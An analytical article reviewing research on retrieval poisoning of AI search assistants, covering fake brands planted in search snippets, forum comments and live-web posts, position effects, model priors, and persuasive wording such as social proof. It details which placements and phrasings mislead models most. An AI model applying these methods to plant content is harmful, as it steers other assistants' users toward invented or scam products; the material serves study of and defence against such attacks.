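To measure the effect of planted text, Zhang and colleagues changed the agents' search results rather than the web pages themselves. If a search returned the target page, their software added a short passage praising an invented business or product; otherwise it added nothing.

In the main experiment, the agents saw only search snippets, the lines of text under each link. A typical snippet had about 25 words, and the planted text added about 13. With one page altered, the three agents named the brand in 38–51% of the runs in which the text reached them. The abstract gives this range as a share of all reports, but the detailed results show that it applies only to runs with exposure. The share of all reports was 22–37%. Planting the text on three pages exposed the agents more often and raised the share of exposed runs that named the brand to 42–62%.

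Even fewer words can work, though less often. On the Comcast questions, about eight planted words got the brand mentioned in 15–43% of exposed runs. With about 21 words, Co-STORM named the brand every time and STORM named it 89% of the time. OmniThink named it 25–50% of the time at every length, probably because it keeps only the passages that best match each section of its report.

Some agents can retrieve the full text of a page, where much more text surrounds a planted comment. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding about 130 words to the end of Reddit threads that were typically 1,000 words long. The planted text made up at most 4% of everything the agent retrieved, yet the agents named the brand in 30–53% of exposed runs. That rate was only 9 to 12 percentage points lower than with snippets from the same number of target pages. However, the planted passage was ten times longer than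 in the snippet test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra surrounding text.

A further test on medical supplements shows why it helps to measure exposure separately from how often an exposed agent is misled. Zhang and colleagues adapted 460 questions from Reddit and tried to make Co-STORM recommend a compound that doesn't exist. Co-STORM named the compound in 46.5% of the runs where the planted text reached it, close to the 50.6% in the main experiment. But the questions were more varied, so the text reached it in only 21.5% of runs, about a third as often as before, and the overall rate was 10%.

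Zhang and colleagues could not test planted content on OpenAI Deep Research or Gemini Deep Research. Those systems search on their developers' own servers, where outsiders can't alter the results, and the researchers considered it unethical to put false content on the live web. They could only count the sources that the two systems cited. User-generated pages accounted for 12.1% of Gemini's citations and 0.4% of OpenAI's. The low figure for OpenAI suggests less exposure, but an agent can read a page without citing it. The figure also doesn't measure how OpenAI's model would treat a planted comment that it did retrieve.

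### The top result and the other nine

In Luo and Chen's saved search results, user-generated pages, on which anyone can post, held 52.4% of first places, about a quarter of second and third places, and 18.7% of fourth to tenth places. For 74% of queries, at least one of the top three results was user-generated. These are minimum figures, because Luo and Chen classified 63 sites by hand and counted every other site as commercial. If all the unclassified sites were user-generated, they and the pages already counted would hold 66.7% of first places.

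The top-ranked page also seems to influence the model most. Luo and Chen tested six open-weights models on 45 digital products, changing the brand on a single page at each of the ten ranks in turn. When the planted brand was on the top-ranked page, the two worst models, GLM-4.6V-Flash and Ministral, recommended it for 27% of products, and the other four did so for 2–11%. At rank two, no model exceeded 4%. GLM and Ministral rose to 13% and 11% at rank three, but from rank five down all six models were at 4% or below.

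Luo and Chen conclude that the first page a model reads dominates its recommendation. But in their test, the first page differs from the others in content as well as position. It may match the question better, or be a forum thread full of recommendations. In another experiment, with three edited pages in the bundle, they moved user-generated pages to the end without changing any text, and the fooled rate of the same six models fell from 50.4% to 42.1%. Order therefore matters by itself, but this experiment didn't measure how much of the gap between first and second place it explains.

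In another test with the same models and products, Luo and Chen changed the brand on more and more pages. The table gives the percentage of products for which each model named the fake brand.

| Model | 1 page | 2 pages | 3 pages | 5 pages | 7 pages | 10 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 | 9 | 20 | 27 | 36 | 44 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2 | 7 | 16 | 42 | 53 | 73 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 11 | 22 | 38 | 62 | 80 |
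| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 24 | 36 | 44 | 40 | 73 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 27 | 49 | 58 | 73 | 87 | 100 |
| Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 27 | 49 | 64 | 78 | 91 | 98 |

The comparison between models depends on how much planted text there is. With one edited page, Qwen3.6-27B named the fake brand for five products and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B for one, a difference that could easily be chance. With three pages, they were about level. With ten, the larger model named it 44% of the time and the smaller 80%, an advantage for the larger model that a test with one planted page would have missed.

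The 45 products come from the three categories in which the twelve models had the lowest average fooled rates in FORGE's main test, so one page might fool models more often in other categories, such as restaurant recommendations. But an ordinary user can't change the brand name in someone else's review, so to reproduce FORGE's edit on the live web, an attacker would have to write a new page and get it to the top of the results. Adding a comment to a thread that already ranks well, as in WARP, is much easier.

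### One mention in an ordinary article

Planted text doesn't have to praise anything. In *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, Kriplani (2026) used a multi-step language-model program to rewrite one sentence in each of 1,000 informational articles so that it mentioned an invented brand once, without recommending it. The program chose the sentence and rejected versions that sounded like advertising. In a small blind test, readers called the edited paragraphs promotional 31% of the time, compared with 57% for paragraphs from a simpler method.

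Kriplani then checked whether each mention was retrieved and whether it reached the answer. The system split the articles into short passages and gave the model the ten that best matched each question. None of the questions named the brand. When the question closely matched the edited article and the brand belonged to the article's field, the model received the passage with the brand 82.2% of the time. For broader questions about the field, it received the passage 48.0% of the time. In most cases where the passage was retrieved, it came first, which FORGE's position test suggests is the most effective place.

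These exposure rates are much higher than an attacker could expect on the web. The collection held only the 1,000 articles, and Kriplani assumes that the edited one is already in it. A web search engine would have to index the article and then rank it above a vast number of others.

The models' behaviour after exposure is more relevant here, because all five received the same passages. The table covers brands from the article's own field.

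| Model | Mention given exposure, close questions (%) | Mention given exposure, broader questions (%) | Recommended, all close questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.2 | 44.7 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.1 | 52.3 | 32.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 63.7 | 50.9 | 33.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 60.2 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9 | 66.8 | 45.3 |

The strong form of the claim predicts this order. GPT-5-mini, probably the most capable of the five, repeated the brand most often, and Llama, one of the two smallest, repeated it least. They also ranked first and last when the brand came from a different field.

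This is still weak evidence that more capable models are easier to mislead. A passing mention makes no claim for a model to doubt, and a model that writes fuller answers will repeat more names, whether or not they were planted. Kriplani's measures can't separate this effect from credulity. The recommendation rates are more relevant to buyers, but GPT-5-mini judged which answers, including its own, counted as recommendations. Three of the five models also have only 8 or 9 billion parameters, so the comparison provides little evidence about the most capable commercial models.

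### Planting on the live web

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published invented material on the live web, which Zhang and colleagues did not do. They first recorded which sites ten AI search services cite, and found that on average about eight of a service's ten most-cited sites accept posts from ordinary users. In April 2026 they posted 27 articles on nine of these sites. One set described a made-up concept, another argued for an opinion, and the third promoted an invented product. Each article contained distinctive phrases or figures so the researchers could recognise its content in an answer.

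Within seven days, eight of the ten services, all but Qwen and DeepSeek, cited an article about the made-up concept. From a service's first citation onward, 62.9% of its answers cited the material and 32.2% repeated a distinctive detail. Only three services cited the invented product, and after the first citation just 4 of 85 answers repeated a detail. Unlike the concept, the product had to compete with honest pages about real rivals, though Liu and colleagues note that the topics differ in other ways too. They also tried three posts on each of ten more invented topics, including foods, places and products, and nine of these topics produced at least one citation or repeated detail.

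Where they posted mattered more than how often. For five obscure local topics, they put one article on a site the services often cite and a matching article on a site the services rarely or never cite. The article on the favoured site always appeared in the services' answers first. On the best of the less favoured sites, it took 20 posts to get any result, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog produced no citation within a week. In a separate test on the news portal Sohu, a topic with 20 posts received 128 citations and a topic with one post received 24. Twenty times as many posts therefore produced only about five times as many citations.

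Liu and colleagues deleted the 27 articles after eleven days, but Doubao kept citing the deleted pages about the concept for the remaining four days of the test. They also paid a GEO seller $14 to promote a made-up imaging technique. The seller published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and an hour later Doubao cited one of them and repeated its invented terms.

These results show that anyone with an ordinary account can get invented material into the answers of popular assistants, but not which assistant's model is harder to mislead. DeepSeek never cited the planted articles, yet DeepSeek V4 Pro named the fake brand for more than half of the products in FORGE. DeepSeek's search may never have found the articles, in which case its model never saw them. Perplexity cited the made-up concept in 37.1% of answers after its first citation but never repeated a distinctive detail, while Doubao repeated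 one in 65.7%. That difference reflects the models' own behaviour more closely, but each model still received pages selected by its own service.

The BBC's hot-dog test has the same problem. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Thomas Germain said his personal site gets little traffic, so the false ranking didn't need a popular host. According to his article as reprinted in the Namibian Sun, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI search summaries repeated the ranking, sometimes noting that it might be a joke, but Anthropic's Claude did not. The test doesn't show whether Claude judged the page implausible or its search didn't return the page.

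Nobody can now repeat Germain's hoax under the same conditions. Gizmodo later found that Google's answer said no prominent technology journalists were known to eat hot dogs competitively, and that ChatGPT no longer described Germain as one who did. After further questioning, Google's summary mentioned a misinformation case based on fabricated blog posts, so coverage of the hoax had probably entered the search results. An answer can therefore improve because the web has changed, even with the same model.

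Published demonstrations also tend to be the successful ones. Marketplace mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. A failed attempt would have left little to report, so we can't use such stories to estimate how often planting works.

### Audits of assistants in use

An audit avoids that bias by asking a fixed set of questions and counting every answer. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and researchers from NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, wrote 30 questions based on false stories promoted by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", which is a useful counterweight to the hot-dog case. But such propaganda often attracts fact-checks and news coverage that an assistant can find alongside the false story, while a fake lunch-box brand usually attracts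 neither.

*AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked assistants where to buy about 151 brands. Risky shops, such as sites impersonating real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky shop, 57% recommended it and 9% warned against it. Smaller brands were the most affected.

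Other checks found similar results. TechSpot reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found links in ChatGPT's shopping results to cloned shops posing as the British retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. In *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, the security company Netcraft reports that it asked four assistants for the login pages of large banks and retailers and found malicious links in 1.7% of their answers.

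It isn't clear how much of this is planted content. Scammers also build fake shops to catch people using ordinary search engines, and an assistant may come across them without being targeted. *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* (Shah, 2026) reports that a representative of Ask Silver said only that ChatGPT "might" have been deliberately poisoned.

Podqi's percentages also don't rank the models by how easily they are misled. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Gemini's search returned a risky shop for 5% of questions and its model showed the shop in 80% of those cases, while Perplexity's search returned one for 50% of questions and its model showed it in 30% of those. The overall rates would be 4% and 15%, the same as Podqi found, yet Perplexity's model would be much better at rejecting risky shops. To rule this out, an auditor would need to know everything each assistant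 retrieved, and consumer assistants generally show little more than the pages they cite.

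## What the model already knows

A model that reads about Tarnwick, the invented lunch-box brand, can draw on both the evidence bundle and its prior knowledge. Researchers call a disagreement between the two a knowledge conflict, and the outcome seems to depend heavily on the market.

FORGE's results vary widely by product type. Across the twelve models, the fake brand appeared in 22.8% of answers about phones and computers and 81.7% of answers about restaurants. That gap is almost as wide as the one between the best and worst models.

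### Prior odds and the weight of the pages

A simple model of the conflict uses odds. Before reading anything, the assistant's knowledge of a market implies some odds that an unfamiliar brand belongs among the best five. Reading the pages multiplies those odds by some factor. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after reading = log-odds before reading + *w*

*w*, the natural logarithm of the factor, is the weight the assistant gives to what it reads. A language model doesn't literally do this sum, but the equation separates two influences on the model's answer.

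Models know nothing about an invented brand, so the prior odds are those for unknown brands in general. When Luo and Chen asked twelve models for recommendations without giving them any web pages, a fake brand name appeared in 5 of 1,680 answers. All five were coincidences, such as two ordinary Chinese words that happened to spell the name.

A few makers dominate the phone market, and any large model has read about them many times. Suppose the odds that an unknown maker belongs in the top five are 1 to 200, and three positive reviews multiply those odds by 50. The odds become 50 to 200, or 1 to 4, which is a 20% chance. In natural logarithms, the calculation is −5.3 + 3.9 = −1.4.

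An unknown name is much less surprising among restaurants in one city, because most have little written about them online and new ones keep opening. If the odds start at 1 to 10, the same three reviews raise them to 5 to 1, an 83% chance (−2.3 + 3.9 = 1.6). These numbers are invented to come close to FORGE's rates, so the match is not evidence for the equation. The example does show how the same reviews, given the same weight, can persuade a model in one market but not in another.

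A more capable model has different prior odds and updates them more in response to the reviews. It has learned more about phones, so its prior odds for an unknown maker might be 1 to 1,000. It has learned only slightly more about restaurants, because there was little to learn from, so those odds might be 1 to 12. It also makes better use of context, so the same three reviews multiply the odds by 100 instead of 50.

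| Made-up case | Prior odds | Factor from the pages | Odds after reading | Chance of naming the brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, phones | 1 to 200 | 50 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Stronger model, phones | 1 to 1,000 | 100 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Weaker model, restaurants | 1 to 10 | 50 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| Stronger model, restaurants | 1 to 12 | 100 | about 8 to 1 | 89% |

The stronger model is fooled less often than the weaker one about phones, but more often about restaurants. The fooled rate rises when the product of the prior odds and the factor from the pages rises. The factor doubled for both topics, while the odds fell to a fifth of their previous value for phones and only to five-sixths for restaurants. Someone testing these two models could therefore conclude either that capability protects against misleading pages or that it makes models easier to fool, depending on which topic they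 tested.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, describe the same contest with one more quantity, a trust weight λ between 0 and 1. Each possible answer has a score from memory and a score from a second run with the pages in the prompt, and the model picks the answer with the highest weighted sum of the two. If *a* is the real brand and *b* the planted one, *b* wins when

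(1 − λ) × (page score of *b* − page score of *a*) > λ × (memory score of *a* − memory score of *b*)

The margin printed by Mohsin and colleagues omits λ and reverses a sign, so it doesn't follow from their own rule. Adding λ allows two models with equal knowledge and reading skill to behave differently, because one relies more on memory. They describe λ as a by-product of training that nobody has tuned for accuracy, and say it is higher for well-known facts. They don't estimate it for any model, so the equation is a useful description but not yet a tested theory.

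### Fifteen markets

Each rate in the table comes from 180 answers, 15 from each model.

| Category in FORGE | Fooled rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Restaurants and other dining | 81.7 |
| Personal services | 60.6 |
| Supplements | 60.0 |
| Skincare | 56.7 |
| Clothing | 48.9 |
| Underwear | 42.2 |
| Cycling | 39.4 |
| Bags and shoes | 36.7 |
| Fitness | 34.4 |
| Makeup | 32.8 |
| Camping | 32.8 |
| Hospitality | 31.7 |
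| Electronics accessories | 30.6 |
| Home appliances | 30.0 |
| Phones and computers | 22.8 |

Luo and Chen interpret this as a divide between technical products with established brands and everyday purchases that depend on local taste. The English version of the test fits that interpretation, with rates of 43% for smartphones, 58% for skincare and 87% for restaurants in San Francisco. Hospitality fits less neatly, because it is as local as dining but has a rate close to that of home appliances, perhaps because it includes famous hotel chains.

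To test whether knowledge explains the pattern, the researchers gave six open-weights models the same shopping queries without any web pages and collected five brands from each. They used agreement between the models as the measure of knowledge, assuming that models which know a market will name the same leading brands. They didn't check whether the brands were good choices.

Luo and Chen measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Suppose models A and B each name five lunch-box makers and have three in common. Together they name seven, so the index is 3/7, or 0.43. If model C also names five but shares only one with each of them, those two pairs score 1/9, or 0.11, and the mean over the three pairs is 0.22. With six models there are fifteen pairs, and Luo and Chen averaged first over the pairs and then over the products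 in each category.

Categories with more agreement had lower fooled rates. The correlation was −0.65, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be no relationship. Its square is 0.42, so differences in agreement statistically account for about 42% of the variation in fooled rates between categories.

Fifteen points are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.87 to −0.21, so the relationship could be anything from very close to weak. Nine of the fifteen categories have fooled rates between 30% and 43%, so the few markets with the highest and lowest rates probably account for much of the correlation.

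Low agreement between models can mean that they know little about a market or that the market has many reasonable answers. For example, two models might know the same fifty good restaurants in Shenzhen but each name a different five.

In a crowded market, the pages also feature more brands. The ten pages for a typical dining query had nine different leading brands, while those for phones had about seven. The attack put one fake name on three pages. A fake restaurant usually competed with real ones that had one page each, but a fake phone might compete with a real maker that had two or three. In the log-odds equation, the planted pages therefore carried more relative weight in dining, regardless of what the model already knew. Page variety can't fully explain the results, since skincare pages were even more varied than dining pages, yet skincare's fooled rate was 25 percentage points lower.

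### The regression

Luo and Chen's further analysis gives some evidence that the pages themselves affect how often a model is fooled. For four open-weights models, the number of different real brands in a category's pages correlated with the model's fooled rate at 0.59 to 0.83. Alignment, the share of a model's own brands that appeared at least twice in the other models' lists, correlated more weakly with the fooled rate, at −0.45 to −0.67.

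Luo and Chen then fitted a regression, an equation that predicts the fooled rate from several measures. Its inputs were the model's identity, its alignment, and the number of different brands that the models named from memory in each category. Five models and fifteen categories gave 75 rates to predict. To avoid overstating the equation's accuracy, they left out one rate at a time, fitted the equation to the others and predicted the missing one. These predictions accounted for 67% of the variation. A version with two more inputs and only four models accounted for 73%. The model's identity, without any information about brands, accounted for 43%.

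These figures are respectable, but the test is easier than it sounds. When the equation predicts one model's rate for dining, the data still include the other four models' dining rates. Luo and Chen don't report a test that leaves out a whole category at a time, which would show whether the equation works for a new market.

The regression also can't show whether memory or market variety is responsible, because the two brand measures overlap so much that 58% of what they add to the prediction is shared. Luo and Chen conclude that the number of brands in a market is the main driver, and that alignment follows from it. In their abstract, they make a slightly different claim, linking vulnerability to a lack of stable prior knowledge. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving real brands the same number of supporting pages in every market.

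### Where the gap between siblings appears

A correlation across markets also can't show that a model which knows more resists more. A better test is to compare sibling models within the same market. The rates below come from regrouping FORGE's results into local services and physical goods.

| Model | Dining, services and hospitality, 45 products (%) | Goods, 180 products (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 53 | 26 |
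| Qwen3.5-9B | 58 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58 | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 49 |

The Qwen pair's results fit the prior-knowledge explanation. The larger model did much better than the smaller one on goods, where it could have learned more brands, but only two products better on local services.

For Gemini, the gap is again widest on goods, but the larger model, Pro, did worse. Pro is unlikely to know fewer washing machine brands than Flash, yet it recommended the fake brand for six of the fifteen home appliances and Flash for none. If Pro only gave more weight to the pages, the log-odds equation would predict about the same increase in log-odds in both columns, but the actual increase is about four times as large on goods. A difference in λ is more likely. Flash may rely more on memory, which helps a lot with washing machines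 and little with noodle shops, but nobody has tested this.

The Claude models show none of the expected difference between markets. Both named the fake brand for nearly half of the goods, although they surely know the main makers. So a model needs to use its knowledge to question what it reads, not just have it.

### Experiments since 2021

Research on this question began with factual questions. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre and colleagues (2021) took a passage that contained the answer to a question, replaced the answer with another name of the same kind, and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original answer must have relied on memory. They called this method entity substitution, and FORGE's default attack applies it to brands. The models they tested often kept the memorised answer, especially when the names were familiar, according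 to the summary of the work in *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025).

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie et al., 2024) found that a coherent passage contradicting the memory of newer chat models usually changed their answer. But when the models were also given a passage that supported their memory, they tended to keep their original answer. According to Sun and colleagues, Kortukov and others found that, with real documents, a model was more likely to keep its original wrong answer if that answer appeared anywhere in the text. These findings support Luo and Chen's guess that passage injection works less well because the real brands stay on the page.

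*ClashEval* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested models with passages about topics such as drug doses and sports records, altered to differ from the truth by varying amounts. Models adopted a false figure less often when it was further from the truth and more often when they were less confident in their own answer. Both results fit the log-odds equation, in which a weaker prior and a more believable claim have the same effect on the answer.

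*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) provides the best-known evidence that larger models give more weight to context. Its prompts included worked examples with reversed labels, such as positive film reviews labelled "negative". Small models mostly ignored the reversal and kept labelling by the ordinary meaning of the words. Large models followed the examples, overriding what they had learned in training.

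That ability helps a user who wants to define a new task, but it is also roughly what an attacker needs. However, examples in a prompt come from the user and show the model what to do, while a forum thread is only one source among ten. A model could be excellent at learning reversed labels and still discount a stranger's praise for Tarnwick. The experiment supports the idea that *w* can grow with model size, but it doesn't show that this happens with web pages.

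### When memory should win

Whether a model should follow a page depends on the task, and Sun and colleagues studied this in their experiments. They first established what a model believed by checking that it gave the same answer to several phrasings of a question and rejected the alternative. Then they gave it a passage that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model believed that a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction attributed them to Mars's gravity, and an absurd one to a dance party.

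Five of the six models tested were small open ones with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the sixth was OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When the task was to copy a sentence from the passage, it hardly mattered whether the passage contradicted the model's beliefs. When the instructions were to answer only from the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its beliefs. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, scoring about 31 percentage points lower on absurd passages than on passages that agreed with its beliefs.

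When told to rely only on memory, GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem of following the text. It answered 89.2% of the questions correctly when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it absurdly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. The strongest of the six models thus relied on memory when it should have followed the text, and vice versa. This is easier to explain if both memory and the text strongly influence a model's answers than if the model has a general tendency to favor one of them.

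Shopping questions rarely include either kind of instruction. Of the three kinds of passage, the plausible contradiction is most like planted content, because a seller who wants customers has no reason to write something absurd.

Sun and colleagues also repeated the contradicting passage several times within the prompt, which made models rely on it more. In some tests, repetition increased reliance as much as a carefully written explanation did. The remaining errors favoured whichever answer appeared more often. This fits FORGE's finding that the fake brand does better as it appears on more pages. Models may give weight to repetition whether or not the sources are independent.

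*Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Or, 2026) compared model sizes more directly, using three Qwen2.5 models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved text.) The test had 1,000 questions from each of three quiz collections. Software replaced the true answer in each passage with a made-up name, much as Longpre and colleagues did.

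| Model | True answer despite the false passage (%) | True answer with no passage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 34.9 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 33.1 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 42.5 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.1 | 62.0 |

Or calls large models' tendency to ignore the evidence they receive "prior dominance" and treats it as a weakness. It is one when a company wants a model to read its latest price list, but it also helps protect the model against planted content. On Or's figures, larger models would be safer from such content, which counts against the strong form of the claim that more capable models are easier to mislead.

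The models differ partly because some could answer more questions without a passage. Assuming that they resisted the passage only on questions they could answer without it, the two smaller Qwen models resisted on about 65% of those questions, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen and GPT-4o-mini both resisted on about 76%.

The figures also overstate how often the models gave the true answer, because Or counted a success whenever the model assigned the true answer an average probability above 5% per token, even if it preferred the false one. The made-up names came from a random generator and may have looked odd in their passages, which a larger model could notice more easily. The test used quiz questions, whose answers large models are especially likely to have memorised. The results may apply to questions about phones, but they are weak evidence for questions about restaurants that opened last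 month.

### Claims that memory cannot check

If stronger models rely more on memory, they should resist claims that contradict it, however an attacker words them. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested several kinds of planted claim on eight models, using questions from three standard collections. The planted text was one short document, usually read alongside genuine ones. Some planted documents just asserted a wrong answer, some named the right answer and explained why readers should reject it, and some presented the wrong answer as a recent update.

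In tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, an explained contradiction, which supplies a reason to distrust memory, lost more of its effect on stronger models than a bare assertion did. The explained contradiction succeeded in 83.5% of cases on four cheaper models and 53.2% on four stronger ones, while bare assertion succeeded in 54.7% and 42.8%. The explained contradiction still succeeded more often on the stronger group as a whole, but on GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the test, both succeeded about 40% of the time. These results conflict with an implication of the paper's background discussion. It suggests that a bare assertion may lose its force on stronger models because those models check it against what they know, which implies that an explained contradiction should hold up better.

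Zhurekbay and colleagues offer a sensible explanation after the fact. Text that names the right answer to deny it may remind a knowledgeable model what to check. A weaker model, with a vaguer memory of the answer, may just accept the text's explanation.

The success rate of claims framed as updates fell less, from 76.5% to 64.7%, and was 79% on GPT-5.5. A model can't check these claims against what it learned in training, because an answer that was correct when training ended may no longer be.

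Every attack in the study worked less well on average against the stronger group of models, so the averages don't support the strong form of the claim. However, the groups sort models only loosely by capability. The stronger group includes GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-5-mini in the cheaper group. The trend among OpenAI's models is also uneven, with the explained contradiction succeeding 52% of the time on GPT-4o, 69% on GPT-5.2 and 40% on GPT-5.5. Zhurekbay and colleagues also counted an attack as successful whenever the wrong answer appeared in the response, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. That could inflate the rates for models that discuss both answers.

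A fake brand is more like the update than the contradiction, because nothing in a model's memory contradicts the claim that Tarnwick makes lunch boxes. A model with more knowledge can fill the list with real brands, but it can't refute a claim about something that supposedly appeared after its training ended. For such products, the model's answer depends mostly on how much weight it gives the pages.

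## Social proof and other persuasive wording in planted text

Shoppers are more likely to trust an unfamiliar brand if they hear that thousands of people have already bought it. Marketers call a claim that many others buy, use or praise something social proof. A seller can plant such a claim in a product description or a forum post, where a model will read it along with everything else. (Models also make up such claims in their own answers, which is a separate problem.)

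Kriplani's test of neutral brand mentions showed that planted text can work without praise. Most other attacks combine the mention with praise, so their effects can't be separated. FORGE, for example, applies whatever a reviewer wrote about the real brand to the fake one. To isolate the effect of the wording, a test has to show the model the same products every time and change only the claims about one of them.

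### One sentence about a coffee machine

Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Beware*, tested models' product recommendations using sets of ten invented products, including coffee machines and cameras. Each model received all ten products in random order, with prices, ratings and descriptions, and a plain request for suggestions. It could recommend any number of them. The researchers altered one product's description, repeated each test 100 times, and recorded how often the model recommended that product and how high the product ranked.

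The researchers altered the descriptions in two ways. In one version, marketing experts added one sentence to the end. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the whole description to include the persuasive claim and paraphrased the other nine products' descriptions so that the altered one wouldn't stand out. The table shows how many of the ten products had a statistically significant change in recommendation rate after the researchers added social proof, and the average change for those products.

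| Model | Rewritten, coffee machines | Rewritten, cameras | Experts' added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 3 products, +15 pp | 3 products, +15 pp | 8 products, +26 pp |
| Llama, 70 billion | 8 products, +19 pp | 5 products, +19 pp | 9 products, +40 pp |
| Llama, 405 billion | 3 products, +20 pp | 5 products, +17 pp | 10 products, +33 pp |
| Mistral Large 2, 123 billion | none | 5 products, +18 pp | 6 products, +22 pp |
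| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 products, +11 pp | 6 products, +14 pp | 10 products, +25 pp |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 products, +10 pp | 8 products, +22 pp | 8 products, +42 pp |

Social proof therefore has an effect beyond that of mentioning the product. Every product was on the list before and after the change, so being listed can't explain the increase. Rewriting alone can't explain it either, because the same kind of rewriting lowered the rate when it added a different kind of claim.

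The averages leave out products without a significant change, so they overstate the typical effect. If those products count as unchanged, the experts' sentence raised the recommendation rate by about 21 percentage points for the smallest Llama model, 36 for the middle one and 33 for the largest. The rewritten descriptions also had the least effect on the smallest model and the most on the middle one. Perhaps a very small model makes less use of such claims. But the models' starting rates could also explain the difference, because a product that a model already recommends in most answers has little room to rise.

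Filandrianos and colleagues draw two conclusions about capability that don't fit together well. They find no clear link between the Llama models' size and susceptibility using mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and 0 if the model leaves the product out. But when they counted how often an altered product rose to first place, Llama 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood out, and they write that more capable models are more susceptible. Six models are too few to support that claim. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but didn't stand out, and Mistral, which resisted best, is larger than two of the Llama models. The results were also much the same when Claude 3.7 used its reasoning mode.

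The effect was smaller with real products. When the researchers added social proof to Amazon descriptions of ten laptops, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recommendation rate rose significantly for three of them, from 12% to 30%, 2% to 13%, and 12% to 32%. Real descriptions are longer, so one claim makes up less of the text, and many already contain sales language.

### Why scarcity and exclusivity backfire

Two other standard sales tactics had the opposite effect. Claims that a product was only for a select group lowered its recommendation rate in all six models, by 16 to 46 pp for four to ten products in each set. Claims that stock was running out lowered the rate by 14 to 23 pp where the effect was significant, though some models' recommendations hardly changed.

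Filandrianos and colleagues find this striking because exclusivity and scarcity both work well on people. One possible explanation is that these claims make the product a worse answer to the question. Someone who asks for a coffee machine without giving other details is probably a typical buyer, and a machine for a select few is less likely to suit them. A machine that has almost sold out may be gone before they order it. Social proof, by contrast, suggests that the product suits most people. On this view, the models respond to what a claim implies about the product, without the pressure that scarcity puts on human buyers.

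This explanation is a guess, but it fits other researchers' results with pressure tactics. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added urgent notes to a weaker candidate's job application, such as a claim that the candidate had a competing offer. All eight models they tested with these notes then chose the best candidate more often, so the notes seem to have hurt the weaker candidate's chances.

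The one exception in their shopping test was that discount and low-stock claims made GPT-4o choose the best product 18 percentage points less often, while the other three large models barely changed. The discount claims may be responsible, because *Bias Beware* found that such claims generally raised a product's recommendation rate.

### When the options are close

In Tang and colleagues' benchmark, the model chooses among five options, one of which is only slightly better than the rest, so that persuasion can affect the choice. In shopping, the best product meets every requirement in the query and the others miss one. In hiring, the best candidate meets three criteria and the others meet two. In paper review, the best option is an accepted paper with high reviewer scores, and the others were borderline rejections. The researchers add a persuasive claim to one of the weaker options and measure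 how often the model still chooses the best one. The benchmark has 200 cases for each kind of task.

The table shows accuracy before and after the change. For shopping and paper review, the added text claimed popularity, such as large sales or wide online interest. For hiring, it was a recommendation from a senior figure, which appeals to authority and isn't strictly social proof.

| Model | Popularity, shopping (%) | Popularity, papers (%) | Authority, hiring (%) |
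|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 70.0 → 53.0 | 54.0 → 49.0 | 62.0 → 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82.5 → 66.5 | 72.0 → 62.0 | 71.3 → 68.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 87.5 → 66.5 | 65.0 → 63.0 | 81.3 → 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.5 → 60.5 | 89.0 → 83.0 | 84.0 → 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.0 → 66.5 | 94.0 → 86.0 | 82.0 → 73.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.5 → 71.0 | 85.0 → 69.0 | 80.0 → 74.5 |
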